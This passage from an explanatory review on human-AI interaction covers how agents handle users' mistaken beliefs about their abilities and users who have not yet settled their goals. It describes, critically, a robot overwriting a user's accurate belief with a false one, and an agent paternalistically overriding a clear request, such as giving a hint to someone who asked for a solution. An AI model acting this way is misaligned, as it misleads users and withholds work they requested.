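The method can also spread errors. A robot can only make corrections that agree with its own model, so one that overestimates its abilities would replace a user's accurate belief with a false one. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the person could dispute an explanation and have the robot update its model instead. They assume that the robot already has an accurate model of the person's beliefs and that the person plans as well as the robot does. Their preliminary evaluation measured how efficiently the algorithms find explanations, but didn't test whether people find them helpful. *The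 Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, a 2020 survey, adds that several explanations can be equally short and cites evidence that people don't value them equally.

Developers can also correct beliefs outside the conversation, for example with a notice beside the text box that lists the assistant's tools. This can be more reliable than the assistant's own account, because the software that connects the tools determines whether it can open a link. A notice can also reach people who would never ask because they think the task is impossible. But the user can't learn from a list of tools whether the agent can transcribe forty tables accurately. For that she needs test results or a demonstration, much as the robot teachers judged their pupils better after seeing them attempt the task. Wang and colleagues also found that failures to explain what an agent is and can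 do recurred during use, so a notice at the start isn't enough.

An agent can also leave the belief uncorrected and behave as the user expects. Chakraborti and colleagues call such behaviour *explicable*. It is usually somewhat less efficient, and it isn't always possible, since Fetch can't safely skip tucking in its arm. In the tables example, the agent would stop after every five.

Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, tested a related idea in experiments with nearly 1,000 people. In one game, a person and an AI moved around a grid without being able to talk, and scored only if they reached matching goals without colliding. AI partners that considered what people would infer from their movements did better than those that didn't. The experiments concern beliefs about an AI's intentions rather than its abilities, but they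 suggest that an AI is more useful when people can tell what it is trying to do, which is harder if it treats "five at a time" as an order one day and a misunderstanding the next.

### Users who haven't decided what they want

These methods all assume that the user already has a goal for the agent to infer. Jo and colleagues argue that people often start a task with only a rough idea of what they want and refine it as they work. They call the resulting failures *Fantasia interactions*, after the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water and falls asleep while it floods the room. For example, an AI system that produces a finished essay from a vague request makes choices about structure and argument that the user hasn't yet considered.

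They describe three ways this can go wrong. The system may act before the user has formed an intention, its first draft may limit the alternatives she then considers, or she may be pleased with a result that doesn't serve her in the long run. They attribute these failures partly to false beliefs about the system's abilities. Users who overestimate an assistant may expect it to work out goals they haven't stated, while those who underestimate it may fall back on generic requests. To support the claim about generic requests, they cite O'Brien and colleagues, whose categories covered only overestimation, so the evidence for that claim is thin.

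The user in the tables example may also want to stop after five because she hasn't decided which columns she needs and expects the first batch to help. She might not be able to say whether she would want the later stops. If the agent transcribed everything and delivered it in batches, she might accept whatever columns it had chosen. Stopping after the first batch, as she asked, would give her time to decide.

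Jo and colleagues propose that a system should work out what kind of task the user is doing and how far she has got, then match its help to that stage. If she is writing an essay, it might ask about her main point early on and write a draft only once she has an outline. They haven't built or tested such a system, but they tried two existing methods on a few realistic requests. They found that one often produced polished work too soon, while the other tended to ask generic questions.

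Their proposal could also lead an agent to override a user who knows what she wants. In one of their examples, a person who asks for the solution to a maths problem may be a student who would learn more from a hint, or an engineer who just needs the answer. An agent that gave the engineer a hint would depart from a clear request because of a wrong guess about her state of mind. Jo and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and suggest that the system show users its estimate of the stage they have reached, so that they can correct it. The engineer could then get her answer after one more exchange.
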